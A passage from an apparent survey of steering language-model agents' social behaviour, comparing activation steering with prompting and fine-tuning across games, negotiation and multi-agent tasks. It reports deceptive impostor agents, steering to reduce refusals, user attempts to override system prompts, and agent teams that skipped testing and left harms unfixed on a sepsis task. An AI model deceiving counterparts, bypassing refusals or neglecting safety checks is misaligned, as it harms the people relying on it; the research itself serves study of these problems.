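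| Defecting in response to a defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Announcing one move and making the other, against an altruistic opponent | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| The same, against a selfish opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Steering made the agent more forgiving and more honest, but the agent kept cooperating with an opponent that never cooperated back. Each time it cooperated, it served five years instead of three. At a cooperation rate of 0.44, this adds almost nine years over ten rounds.

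Two agreeable agents playing each other served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered agents. Across the various pairings, agreeable and conscientious agents also had the lowest joint sentences, but they served the most years themselves.

The joint total can hide exploitation. If steering makes an agent cooperate with a constant defector instead of defecting, the joint sentence falls from six years to five, but the defector goes free and the steered agent serves two more years. An operator who controls both agents might accept this result, but someone relying on the steered agent to represent them would not.

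A fixed vector is likely to cause this problem because it pushes towards agreeableness whatever the opponent does, much as STAR added warmth to a conversation about sledding. A better strategy would be to cooperate with cooperators and stop when the other player takes advantage. The main experiments also never test prompting the agent to be agreeable, so they don't show whether steering was necessary.

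One way to get more conditional behaviour is to learn the steering from the games themselves. Huh and Mohapatra do this in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They learn representations from records of how interactions unfold, rather than by contrasting texts about a trait. These representations should stay consistent over time and separate the factors behind the players' choices.

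They report that social and strategic performance improved consistently for several families of open models on γ-Bench, a collection of cooperative, competitive and mixed games. Learning from whole interactions could in principle capture the difference between a partner who made one bad move and one who always defects, which a single agreeableness vector does not represent. But a steered agent may perform better strategically by leaving another player worse off, so separate scores for the agent and the group would be more informative than an overall improvement.

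### An honest impostor

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a text version of Among Us, a game in which most players are crewmates, who complete tasks around a map, and a few are impostors, who secretly eliminate the crewmates. Players act privately, then meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Agreeable behaviour doesn't help impostors, because they have to lie to survive these meetings.

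Herbster and colleagues applied their honesty direction only to the two impostors. With Llama-3.3-70B, crewmates won 49% of games without steering, 80% with mirror projection and 95% with target projection. Steering the impostors also raised the crewmates' win rate with Qwen3.6-27B.

The researchers counted wins but not lies, so impostors could have lost because they told the truth or because steering made them worse at the game. Herbster and colleagues argue that the second explanation is unlikely because their projection methods preserve general ability. This argument is reasonable for mirror projection, but target projection towards honesty clearly lowered Llama's MMLU score. The 80% result is therefore better evidence about honesty than the 95% result.

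The result is good for the crewmates and shows that steering can overcome an incentive to deceive, but it also means the impostors fail at their assigned job. Everyone who joins the game expects lies, so an honest impostor protects nobody and spoils the game. The same steering would be welcome in an agent with a commercial reason to deceive customers who expect the truth.

Ordinary negotiation falls between these cases. A seller can refuse to reveal the lowest price they would accept without lying about it. The honesty direction might not separate withholding from lying, because it was built from scenarios in which omission counted as dishonesty. That made sense for an agent reporting its own mistakes to someone they affected. In a negotiation, steering with the same direction could lead an agent to volunteer its client's lowest price, which would help the other side at the client's expense.

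Role steering could have the opposite effect, because using DRAS on an impostor would reinforce its instruction to deceive. Steering towards both honesty and the role would not settle which should take priority, and the outcome might depend on little more than how strongly each is applied. Someone has to decide beforehand which parts of a role an agent should refuse to perform.

### A safety lead for the team

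Teams of AI agents can also behave worse than their members would individually, even when nobody has a reason to deceive. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 12 consulting and software tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why this happens and how to prevent it.

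In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program treated no one unnecessarily and everyone else cost $500, the average would be $1,445.

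Either a single agent did the whole task, or a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same Claude model as the manager. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was lower than the single agent's by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7, but by only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So how a model behaves alone or in one team is a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

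Much of the problem on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed.

The most reliable remedy had two parts, both expressed in words. The project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. The table shows the estimated increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team. The last column adjusts this gain for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

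| Arrangement | Gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Both | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |

The lead appears to help mainly by getting someone to test and repair the program. The document has little effect on testing or repair, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it makes each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

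This analysis may overstate how much the three behaviours explain. The model that labelled them had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation also fit the news task less well. With both the lead and the document, most teams scored close to a single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

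Naming a lead changes how the group divides responsibility. DRAS leaves that division in place and changes how closely each agent follows it. The two approaches can conflict. In the sepsis teams, agents often saw a problem and left it alone because it was outside their assigned part. A programmer who fixed such a problem might count as overstepping under the DRAS definition, which does not depend on whether the work was correct or useful.

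That definition allows an agent to point out a problem to whoever is responsible, but this was not enough in the sepsis experiment. The gap remained when programmers were required to report safety concerns to the project manager, who would decide what to do. Unlike the programmers in that arrangement, the safety lead had the authority to make the repair.

Neither team tested role steering together with a safety lead. A sensible experiment would run the sepsis task on open models with DRAS on and off, and count both missed cases and overstepping. The result would probably depend on how the roles were written. DRAS builds its vector from the role instruction, so an instruction that lets one agent fix dangerous faults anywhere should produce a vector that reinforces that permission.

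## Does steering do better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Steering usually does no better than a well-written prompt when the model follows instructions well. It comes closest when the target is a broad trait such as warmth. It can do better than prompting in small models, or when a user's instructions oppose the desired behaviour. Combining steering with a prompt often gives the strongest control. Training on social dialogues has helped models reach their goals over whole conversations, but the researchers did not compare it with steering.

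### The AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two small models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The aim was to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. The researchers used sets of 500 concepts. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction, which the researchers placed before the request.

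A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), addressing the request (i) and fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. Frequent mentions of the bridge therefore can't make up for gibberish in a steered model's answer. The table gives average scores for each model.

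| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting did best overall and improved much more than any other method with the larger model. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text but among the worst for steering, which is further evidence that a direction can detect a property well without being useful for changing it.

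Later methods narrowed the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vector on pairs of answers so that adding it made the model favour the answer with the concept, and removing its direction made the model favour the ordinary answer. In one of the two tests on the 2B model, this vector scored 0.76 and prompting scored 0.70. On the newer Gemma-3 models, prompting still scored higher, with 1.49 against 1.23 at 12 billion parameters and 1.55 against 1.27 at 27 billion.

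### Broad traits and exact words

Many AxBench concepts are close to single words or topics, so they provide little evidence about social behaviour. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested personality and sentiment in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, with targets at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest target is to express it, the second is to express it through self-directed choices, and the third is to include the exact word "self-authored".

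The table gives their results for personality in Llama-3.1-8B. As in AxBench, scores combine how well the response expresses the target, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is, but they run from 0 to 4. The trained vector uses the method that Wu and colleagues developed after AxBench.

| Method | Broad trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
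| Prompt | 2.46 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 2.58 | 2.99 | 0.08 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.86 |

Both vectors beat the plain prompt on broad traits, but the prompt with three examples beat every other method at every level. The ordinary vector was almost useless for exact wording. In a negotiation, being considerate is a broad target and offering Bob two units of firewood is an exact one, so these results suggest using a prompt for the offer.

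Model size matters too. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers used ordinary steering vectors, prompts or both to change a summary's topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity.

In small models, steering generally gave stronger control than prompting. Llama 1B's news summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering raised the score to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equal, because prompting improved more with model size.

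Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but at steering strengths above 2, models repeated themselves and made up facts that fit the target. When steered towards positive sentiment, for example, they sometimes reported happy events that were not in the source. Strong steering reduced summary quality less in larger models.

Braun and colleagues got the best balance of control and quality by combining steering with prompting. In Gemma 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. The combination also increased the damage at high strengths, so its advantage comes from needing less steering. The role-steering method DRAS also combines the two, since it keeps the role instruction in the prompt.

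### What a prompt does to activations

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte look for the reason behind prompting's advantage by measuring how an instruction changes a model's activations:

1. The model receives a question with an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and writes a reply.
2. The researchers run the same reply through the model again, after the question alone.
3. They subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.

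The two runs differ only in the instruction, so the result is the instruction's effect on each token. This effect is strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. For flattery, it was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering.

A fixed steering vector can't reproduce this pattern. Suppose an instruction changes five tokens by 0.2, 3, 0.1, 2.5 and 0.2, an average of 1.2. A fixed vector with the same average effect changes all five by 1.2. That is less than half the instruction's effect on the two important tokens and at least six times its effect on the others. Raising the strength to 3 would be enough for the important tokens but would disturb the others even more.

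Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement for a prompt adds a gate to the steering formula:

A′ = A + αλ(A)z

Here A is the activation before steering, A′ is the activation after it, z is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. The gate, λ(A), is a number calculated from the activation itself:

λ(A) = max(0, w · A + b)

The weights w and the number b are learned. If w · A + b is −0.3 at some token, the gate is closed and the activation doesn't change. If it is 1.5, the program adds 1.5αz to the activation. The gate learns at which tokens a prompt would have had an effect. DRAS also scales its vector at each token, but its gate estimates whether an agent is overstepping its role.

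To train the gate and the vector, the researchers generate replies with a prompt and keep the coherent ones that show the trait. They then run the model on each question and reply without that prompt, with the gated vector switched on, and adjust w, b and z to minimise the mean squared difference between the resulting activations and those the prompt produced. Another version instead maximises the probability of the prompted replies. The gated vector can work better than the prompt because the training data leaves out the prompt's failures.

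### Does the gate explain the difference?

Heyman and Vandeputte tested their method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, three traits from earlier research. They adjusted each steering method until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. All the trained vectors in this table were optimised to match the prompt's activations.

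| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Gated vector, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

With a vector in one layer, the gate added 9 to 25 points. With vectors in every layer, the gate made little difference, and the fixed vectors did better on one model. So pushing equally at every token is only part of the reason ordinary vectors do badly. Training the vector and steering every layer each helped about as much as the gate, or more. The researchers also found that a model's later layers partly correct a fixed push, shifting its effect towards the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

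On AxBench, gated vectors in every layer scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The one-layer versions still scored lower than prompting. Using the vectors in every layer also made the 2B model's answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

Prompting did clearly better than steering in one test of formatting instructions. Gemma-2 9B followed 86% of the instructions when they were in the prompt, 72% with the best steering method, and 93% when the prompt was combined with a gated vector. Some of the instructions contain a detail, such as the number in "Include two sections", that a single vector for dividing a text into sections can't specify. A vector for giving negotiating partners what they want would have the same limitation, since the model would still have to learn from the conversation that Bob wants firewood.

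The method also still requires prompt writing, because someone has to find an instruction that works before the vectors can replace it.

### Learning from good conversations

Training is another way to avoid prompt scaffolding at run time. Two teams trained small models for SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters with private goals talk over several turns. Its tasks include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. A model judge scores how fully each character achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10.

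Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They had noticed that when GPT-4 played both characters, its scores stopped rising after a few turns because each side kept repeating its position. They generated better examples with Qwen2.5-72B, which played both sides and rated its own progress after each message. Depending on the rating, the program let it continue unaided, told it to consider the other side's perspective, or took it through a negotiation procedure:

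1. Each side states its interests and how much each one matters.
2. It estimates the other side's interests and looks for things that it values highly and the other side doesn't.
3. It makes a first proposal.
4. It accepts or revises the other side's proposal, or makes a different one.

The smaller models were trained on 25,900 of the resulting examples and then run without the procedure, which training had in effect built into their weights. The table shows each model's goal scores when it played both characters.

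| Model | All tasks, before → after | Hard tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.27 → 8.73 | 3.41 → 7.28 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8.12 → 8.63 | 6.44 → 7.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.45 → 8.91 | 6.52 → 7.86 |
| GPT-4, without this training | 8.60 | 6.66 |

The trained Mistral also did better than GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the partner, scoring 6.31 to GPT-4's 5.92 on the hard tasks. This comparison matters because two trained models may reach agreement more easily with each other than with a different model. The training had no significant effect on the models' scores on a general knowledge exam.

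Applying the negotiation procedure to every training task left Mistral's score on the hard tasks about the same (7.24) but lowered its score across all tasks from 8.73 to 7.74. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to unnecessary reasoning in simple situations. Training, like steering, can therefore make a model use a social strategy in situations that don't call for it.

### Rewarding each message

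Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own messages and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The difficulty is deciding which messages deserve the reward, since a negotiator can say something foolish and still get a good deal. GPT-4o therefore read each finished conversation and gave every message a credit from 0 to 1:

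reward = G × credit

G is the score for the whole conversation. A message with a credit of 0.5 gets a reward of 4.5 if the conversation scored 9, but 1.5 if it scored 3. Yu and colleagues calculated these rewards separately for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. A separate reward model then learned to predict the average from the conversation up to that message, so it could score new messages during training.

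The trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.17 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as its partner, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role and 6.87 for a Qwen model trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. It scored 8.31 across all tasks, slightly below the 8.41 of EPO, another training method.

Judging messages with hindsight made a large difference. In a test with another partner, the model scored 7.81 on the hard tasks when GPT-4o assigned credit after reading the whole conversation, but 6.69 when GPT-4o read only as far as the message it was judging. The lower score was slightly below the 6.76 from simple imitation. This adds to the doubts about steering experiments that score single messages.

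Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's rating of goal achievement from 7.21 to 7.81, but raised the human rating only from 5.80 to 5.89. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect GPT-4o's biases as a rater. The researchers also point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. None of the three rewards is specifically for honesty, so training could reinforce such claims.

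### Practical differences

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, or a few examples | From 16 short replies to about 1,000 per trait | From 72 examples for an AxBench concept to 25,900 for social dialogue |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Open weights, or control of the system that runs the model | Open weights, or a training service from the model's owner |
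| Running cost | More text to process, and extra replies for some scaffolds | Very small for a single vector | None for a merged adapter, some for adapters that change between users |
| Reversibility | Delete the prompt | Switch off the vector | Detach the adapter, or reload a saved copy of the model |
| Ease of inspection | Anyone can read the instruction | Researchers can measure the vector but have to test what it represents | Hard to tell from the weights what the model has learned |
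| Resistance to contrary instructions | Often weak | Stronger in direct tests | Depends on the training, and jailbreaks can still get around it |

Of the steering studies, Chawla and Dhiman's needed the fewest examples. They found their neuron for social distance with 16 hand-written replies. Being able to undo the change matters most for a system that plays many characters. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls fine-tuning impractical for customer-service bots, tutors and simulations that have to switch personas as they run.

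LoRA adapters reduce this problem but don't remove it. An operator can merge an adapter into the model's weights so that it adds no computation when the model runs. Merging isn't practical for a service with a different adapter for each customer, and switching between adapters takes extra computation.

Wu and colleagues tested how well their trained vectors worked when users told a model to ignore its system prompt. The model had to follow 20 rules about what its answers could contain. At every model size, steering enforced the rules better than a prompt did. Prompts gave less protection in larger models, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to ignore the rules. When users didn't attack the prompt, prompting kept concepts out of answers better than steering did.

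They also tried long prompts full of examples in which a model broke the rules. Against these prompts, steering did much better than a system prompt at the start of the conversation, but only about as well as one placed after the user's message. An operator may therefore be able to get some of the same protection by moving the system prompt.

### Are the comparisons fair?

A method can beat prompting because the prompt was poor. In the personality tests on Llama, prompting did worse than both the ordinary and trained vectors on broad traits, but adding three examples to the prompt was enough to put it ahead of both. Braun and colleagues used simple directives, and the prompts compared with DRAS and STAR were also fairly weak.

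Differences in data can favour either side. In AxBench, the language model wrote each prompt from the concept alone, while the trained methods learned from up to 144 texts, so prompting won with less information. The trained SOTOPIA models had thousands of relevant examples, while GPT-4 had no training for the task. The trained models' higher scores show that the training worked, but GPT-4 with the same negotiation procedure in its prompt would have been a stronger baseline. CoSToM's comparison is better in this respect because all its trained systems used the same data.

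Extra data can also change a method's ranking. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that researchers can label and use for steering, did poorly on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label these features, and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. The original result was therefore partly due to poorly chosen and labelled features.

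Uneven tuning can also skew the comparison. Wu and colleagues gave each combination of training goal and steering method the same number of trial runs, 72 on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. This makes the comparison between trained methods fair, but they do not describe a similar search for the best prompt. Braun and colleagues chose layers by rule of thumb, so their results may understate what steering can do.

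Steering strength needs to be chosen on different examples from those used in the final test, because the best of many strengths may have scored well by luck. AxBench uses five requests to choose among 14 strengths and another five to test the choice. Five requests is a small sample, so the chosen strength may often be wrong for a particular concept. Xu and colleagues also chose strengths on separate examples. Heyman and Vandeputte instead compared methods at equal coherence, which prevents a method from winning by sacrificing quality, but an operator would still have to find the right strength before using the method.

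Most of these general comparisons used single replies from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In both AxBench and the summarisation study, prompting improved more than steering as models grew. A steering method that outperforms a prompt on a 7B model may therefore do worse than the same prompt on a much larger one.

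## How far does a steering effect carry over, and what else does it change?

A steering vector usually has the intended effect on average, but it can push some replies the wrong way and cause unintended changes in other behaviour. How well the effect carries over depends on whether the input, task, model or model size changes.

| Carrying over to | Example | Tests on social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
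| New inputs for the same task | A new message from a friend in need | Common, but mostly reported as averages |
| New social tasks | A vector for emotional support, used in bargaining | Few, and mostly between similar tasks |
| Other models | The same method on Llama and on Qwen | Common, with a new vector for each model |
| Larger models | The same method at 8 and 70 billion parameters | Few |

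### New inputs for the same task

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran an early large test of reliability. They used 40 sets of questions, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes, with Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5 14B Chat. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred that answer:

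preference = logit of the answer with the behaviour − logit of the other answer

Researchers steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the preferences for each question. The line slopes upwards if steering works. For several behaviours, it sloped downwards on almost half of the questions.

Some of this variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was option A, and others when it was option B, even though the training examples had that answer as A and as B equally often.

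Tan and colleagues also added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors generally still worked, though less well on average, especially on Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added text. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it wouldn't otherwise do.

These models are now old, but later work has found the same problem and part of its cause. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in Llama-2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions. It compared vectors built from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. On average, all seven types moved the model's answers in the intended direction, and none was clearly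 the best. But for about a third of inputs the answers moved the opposite way, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering can move an input the wrong way without changing the answer. For example, if it lowers a model's preference for the desired answer from 3 logits to 2.5, the model still gives that answer. But we would expect even a vector with no consistent relation to the behaviour to move 50% of inputs the wrong way.

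Studies of social steering rarely report how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. STAR, for example, made buyers more polite on average, but the average doesn't show how many of their messages became less polite.

### Why some vectors are more reliable

Each pair of contrasting examples gives its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the mean of these differences. Braun and colleagues found that steering works best when the individual differences point in similar directions. Here are two invented sets of differences with the same mean:

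| | Aligned set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (1, 0.2) | (3, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (1, −0.2) | (3, −1) |
| Pair 3 | (1, 0.1) | (−1, 2) |
| Pair 4 | (1, −0.1) | (−1, −2) |
| Mean | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both sets produce the steering vector (1, 0). Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. In the aligned set, every pair's difference has a similarity of at least 0.98 with the steering vector. In the scattered set, the similarity is 0.95 for pairs 1 and 2 but −0.45 for pairs 3 and 4. Adding the vector would move the model away from the behaviour on inputs like those in pairs 3 and 4, even though the average effect over all four pairs is positive.

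Reliability also depended on how much the activations from examples with the behaviour overlapped with those from examples without it. The researchers measured where each activation fell along the line between the two groups' means. The groups were tight and separate for behaviours that were easy to steer, but spread out and overlapping for the others.

Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. That would fit the results on empathy, where warmth, understanding and asking questions responded to different vectors. More than one direction can also steer the same trait. Vectors built from the same examples with different types of prompt steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

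The geometric account is based on one model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so it may not fully explain failures in conversation. It does suggest a quick check. Before using a vector for emotional support, a researcher could measure whether the activation differences between supportive and neutral texts point in similar directions.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another check, which uses the model's last step to convert a vector directly into next-token scores and measures how strongly those scores favour a target word. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well concepts could be steered across five models. It is better suited to concepts with a characteristic word than to warmth, because a warm reply can start in many ways. Testing is still necessary with any such check, because *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that success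 varied with the prompt, the concept, the strength, the method and the model.

### Which behaviours respond?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and compared steering with a simple prompt that told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored how well the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

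| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Agreeableness, extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In a fifth category, style and formatting, steering produced double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

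Bas and Novak argue that steering works for general dispositions and fails where the model needs specific knowledge. A vector can make a model more agreeable, but to play Marie Curie convincingly, the model also has to know about her life and work. Most of the social behaviour that researchers want to steer is closer to agreeableness, which is encouraging. But steering did badly on professions such as doctor, scoring 40 to 60 points below prompting. Role vectors for lawyers and professors did much better in the long conversations studied by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, so how a vector is built may matter as much as the category of behaviour it targets.

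The ranking of categories is also less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers varied the steering strength, personas and style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

Steering produced high trait scores, but its responses were less relevant and coherent than those from prompting. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompting Llama and 82.4 for prompting GPT-4. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The researchers tried strengths up to 20, and both measures fell steadily as strength increased. If the averages include the strongest settings, a carefully chosen strength would do less damage.

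They expected behaviours with a larger separation between positive and negative examples to be easier to steer, but the correlation was almost zero (r = −0.045). The paper describes separation in one place as the distance between mean activations and in another as the difference in trait scores between the two groups of example texts. Neither measures whether the individual examples agree, so the result does not necessarily contradict the geometric account. The aligned and scattered sets above have the same distance between their means, but only the aligned set would steer reliably.

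Their experiment with different amounts of data supports this explanation. With more examples, the distance between the means shrank, but steering improved and worked at higher strengths. A mean of a few examples contains many accidental differences, which make the vector longer without making it more useful. As the number of examples grows, these differences cancel out.

### From one social task to another

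*CoSToM*'s claim to generalise across social tasks has not been tested this way, and STAR used separate vectors for emotional support and bargaining. The best evidence on transfer comes from studies of games and sycophancy.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model with a vector for altruism in three economic games. In the Dictator game, one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. In the Ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, usually leaving both with nothing. Steering towards altruism raised the amounts the model shared or offered in both games and in a third, the Apology game. A model judge also rated its language as more altruistic. This is better evidence than ratings of tone alone, because the vector changed decisions as well as words. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects, so a vector that makes a negotiator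 generous may not make it tougher when reversed.

All three games measure generosity with money, so they are fairly similar. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested a less closely related case by applying existing vectors for roles such as sceptic, judge and peacekeeper, which were not designed to affect sycophancy, to a test of sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for roles involving doubt and scrutiny can achieve 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector does. They also preserve accuracy when the user is right, and they point in a largely different direction from the sycophancy vector.

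A role vector can therefore be useful on a task it was not built for. The honesty direction that carried over to Among Us is another example of transfer. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back, a behaviour closely related to sycophancy. "Sycophancy" may cover several behaviours, and success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another.

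### Measuring side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in September 2025 as *SteeringControl*, measures what else changes when researchers steer a model. The team steered three models to refuse less often, hallucinate less or show less bias, then tested them on 18 datasets that also cover reasoning, moral judgement, honesty and social behaviour.

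Two numbers summarise each experiment. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so raising a score from 80% to 85% counts as 25%. Entanglement measures changes in everything else:

entanglement = √(mean of the squared changes)

If three other scores change by +3, −4 and 0 percentage points, the average change is about −0.3 points, which suggests that almost nothing happened. Entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points, because squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out.

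The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement, so higher numbers are better. A negative number means steering made the target behaviour worse. Each cell lists Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen-2.5-7B second.

| Method | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference (CAA) | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.24 | 4.26 / −0.05 |
| Removing that direction (DIM) | 6.70 / 4.62 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 5.61 / 6.88 |
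| Resetting it to a normal level (ACE) | 7.91 / 9.68 | 0.33 / 1.20 | 4.19 / 2.15 |
| Adding the main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.54 / 0.20 | 1.76 / 0.58 | 2.13 / 5.31 |
| Adding similar directions at several layers (LAT) | −0.29 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.92 | 1.42 / 8.37 |

No method was always best. Ordinary addition, which most social steering uses, had a poor ratio of benefit to side effects in all but one case. A high ratio can also reflect tiny side effects rather than a large benefit, since no method achieved more than 20% of the possible reduction in bias.

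Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. Entanglement for both exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on Qwen, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% on every model. The social tests covered sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and encouraging users to stay. Averaged over the three models, steering against refusal changed the social scores by 12.9 points, almost entirely for the worse. Steering against hallucination changed them by 4.2 points and steering against bias by 3.7, with some scores improving and others worsening.

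Reducing refusals means making a model comply with harmful requests, which Siu and colleagues included as a test of robustness. Someone who wants a kinder model would not do this, so the smaller figures are more relevant. GPT-4o gave the scores for social behaviour, and its agreement with people on these tests is only moderately good (average kappa of 0.71).

The results show that social behaviour is easy to disturb by accident. They don't show what happens when it is the target.

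### One behaviour affects many others

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that includes social targets. It measured how steering each of up to 52 behaviours affected 67 behaviours, covering emotional support, tutoring, coding and safety. The researchers generated about 128,000 replies from each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), and a model judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

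Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation: steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. A vector for being supportive could therefore score well partly because it makes the model say more.

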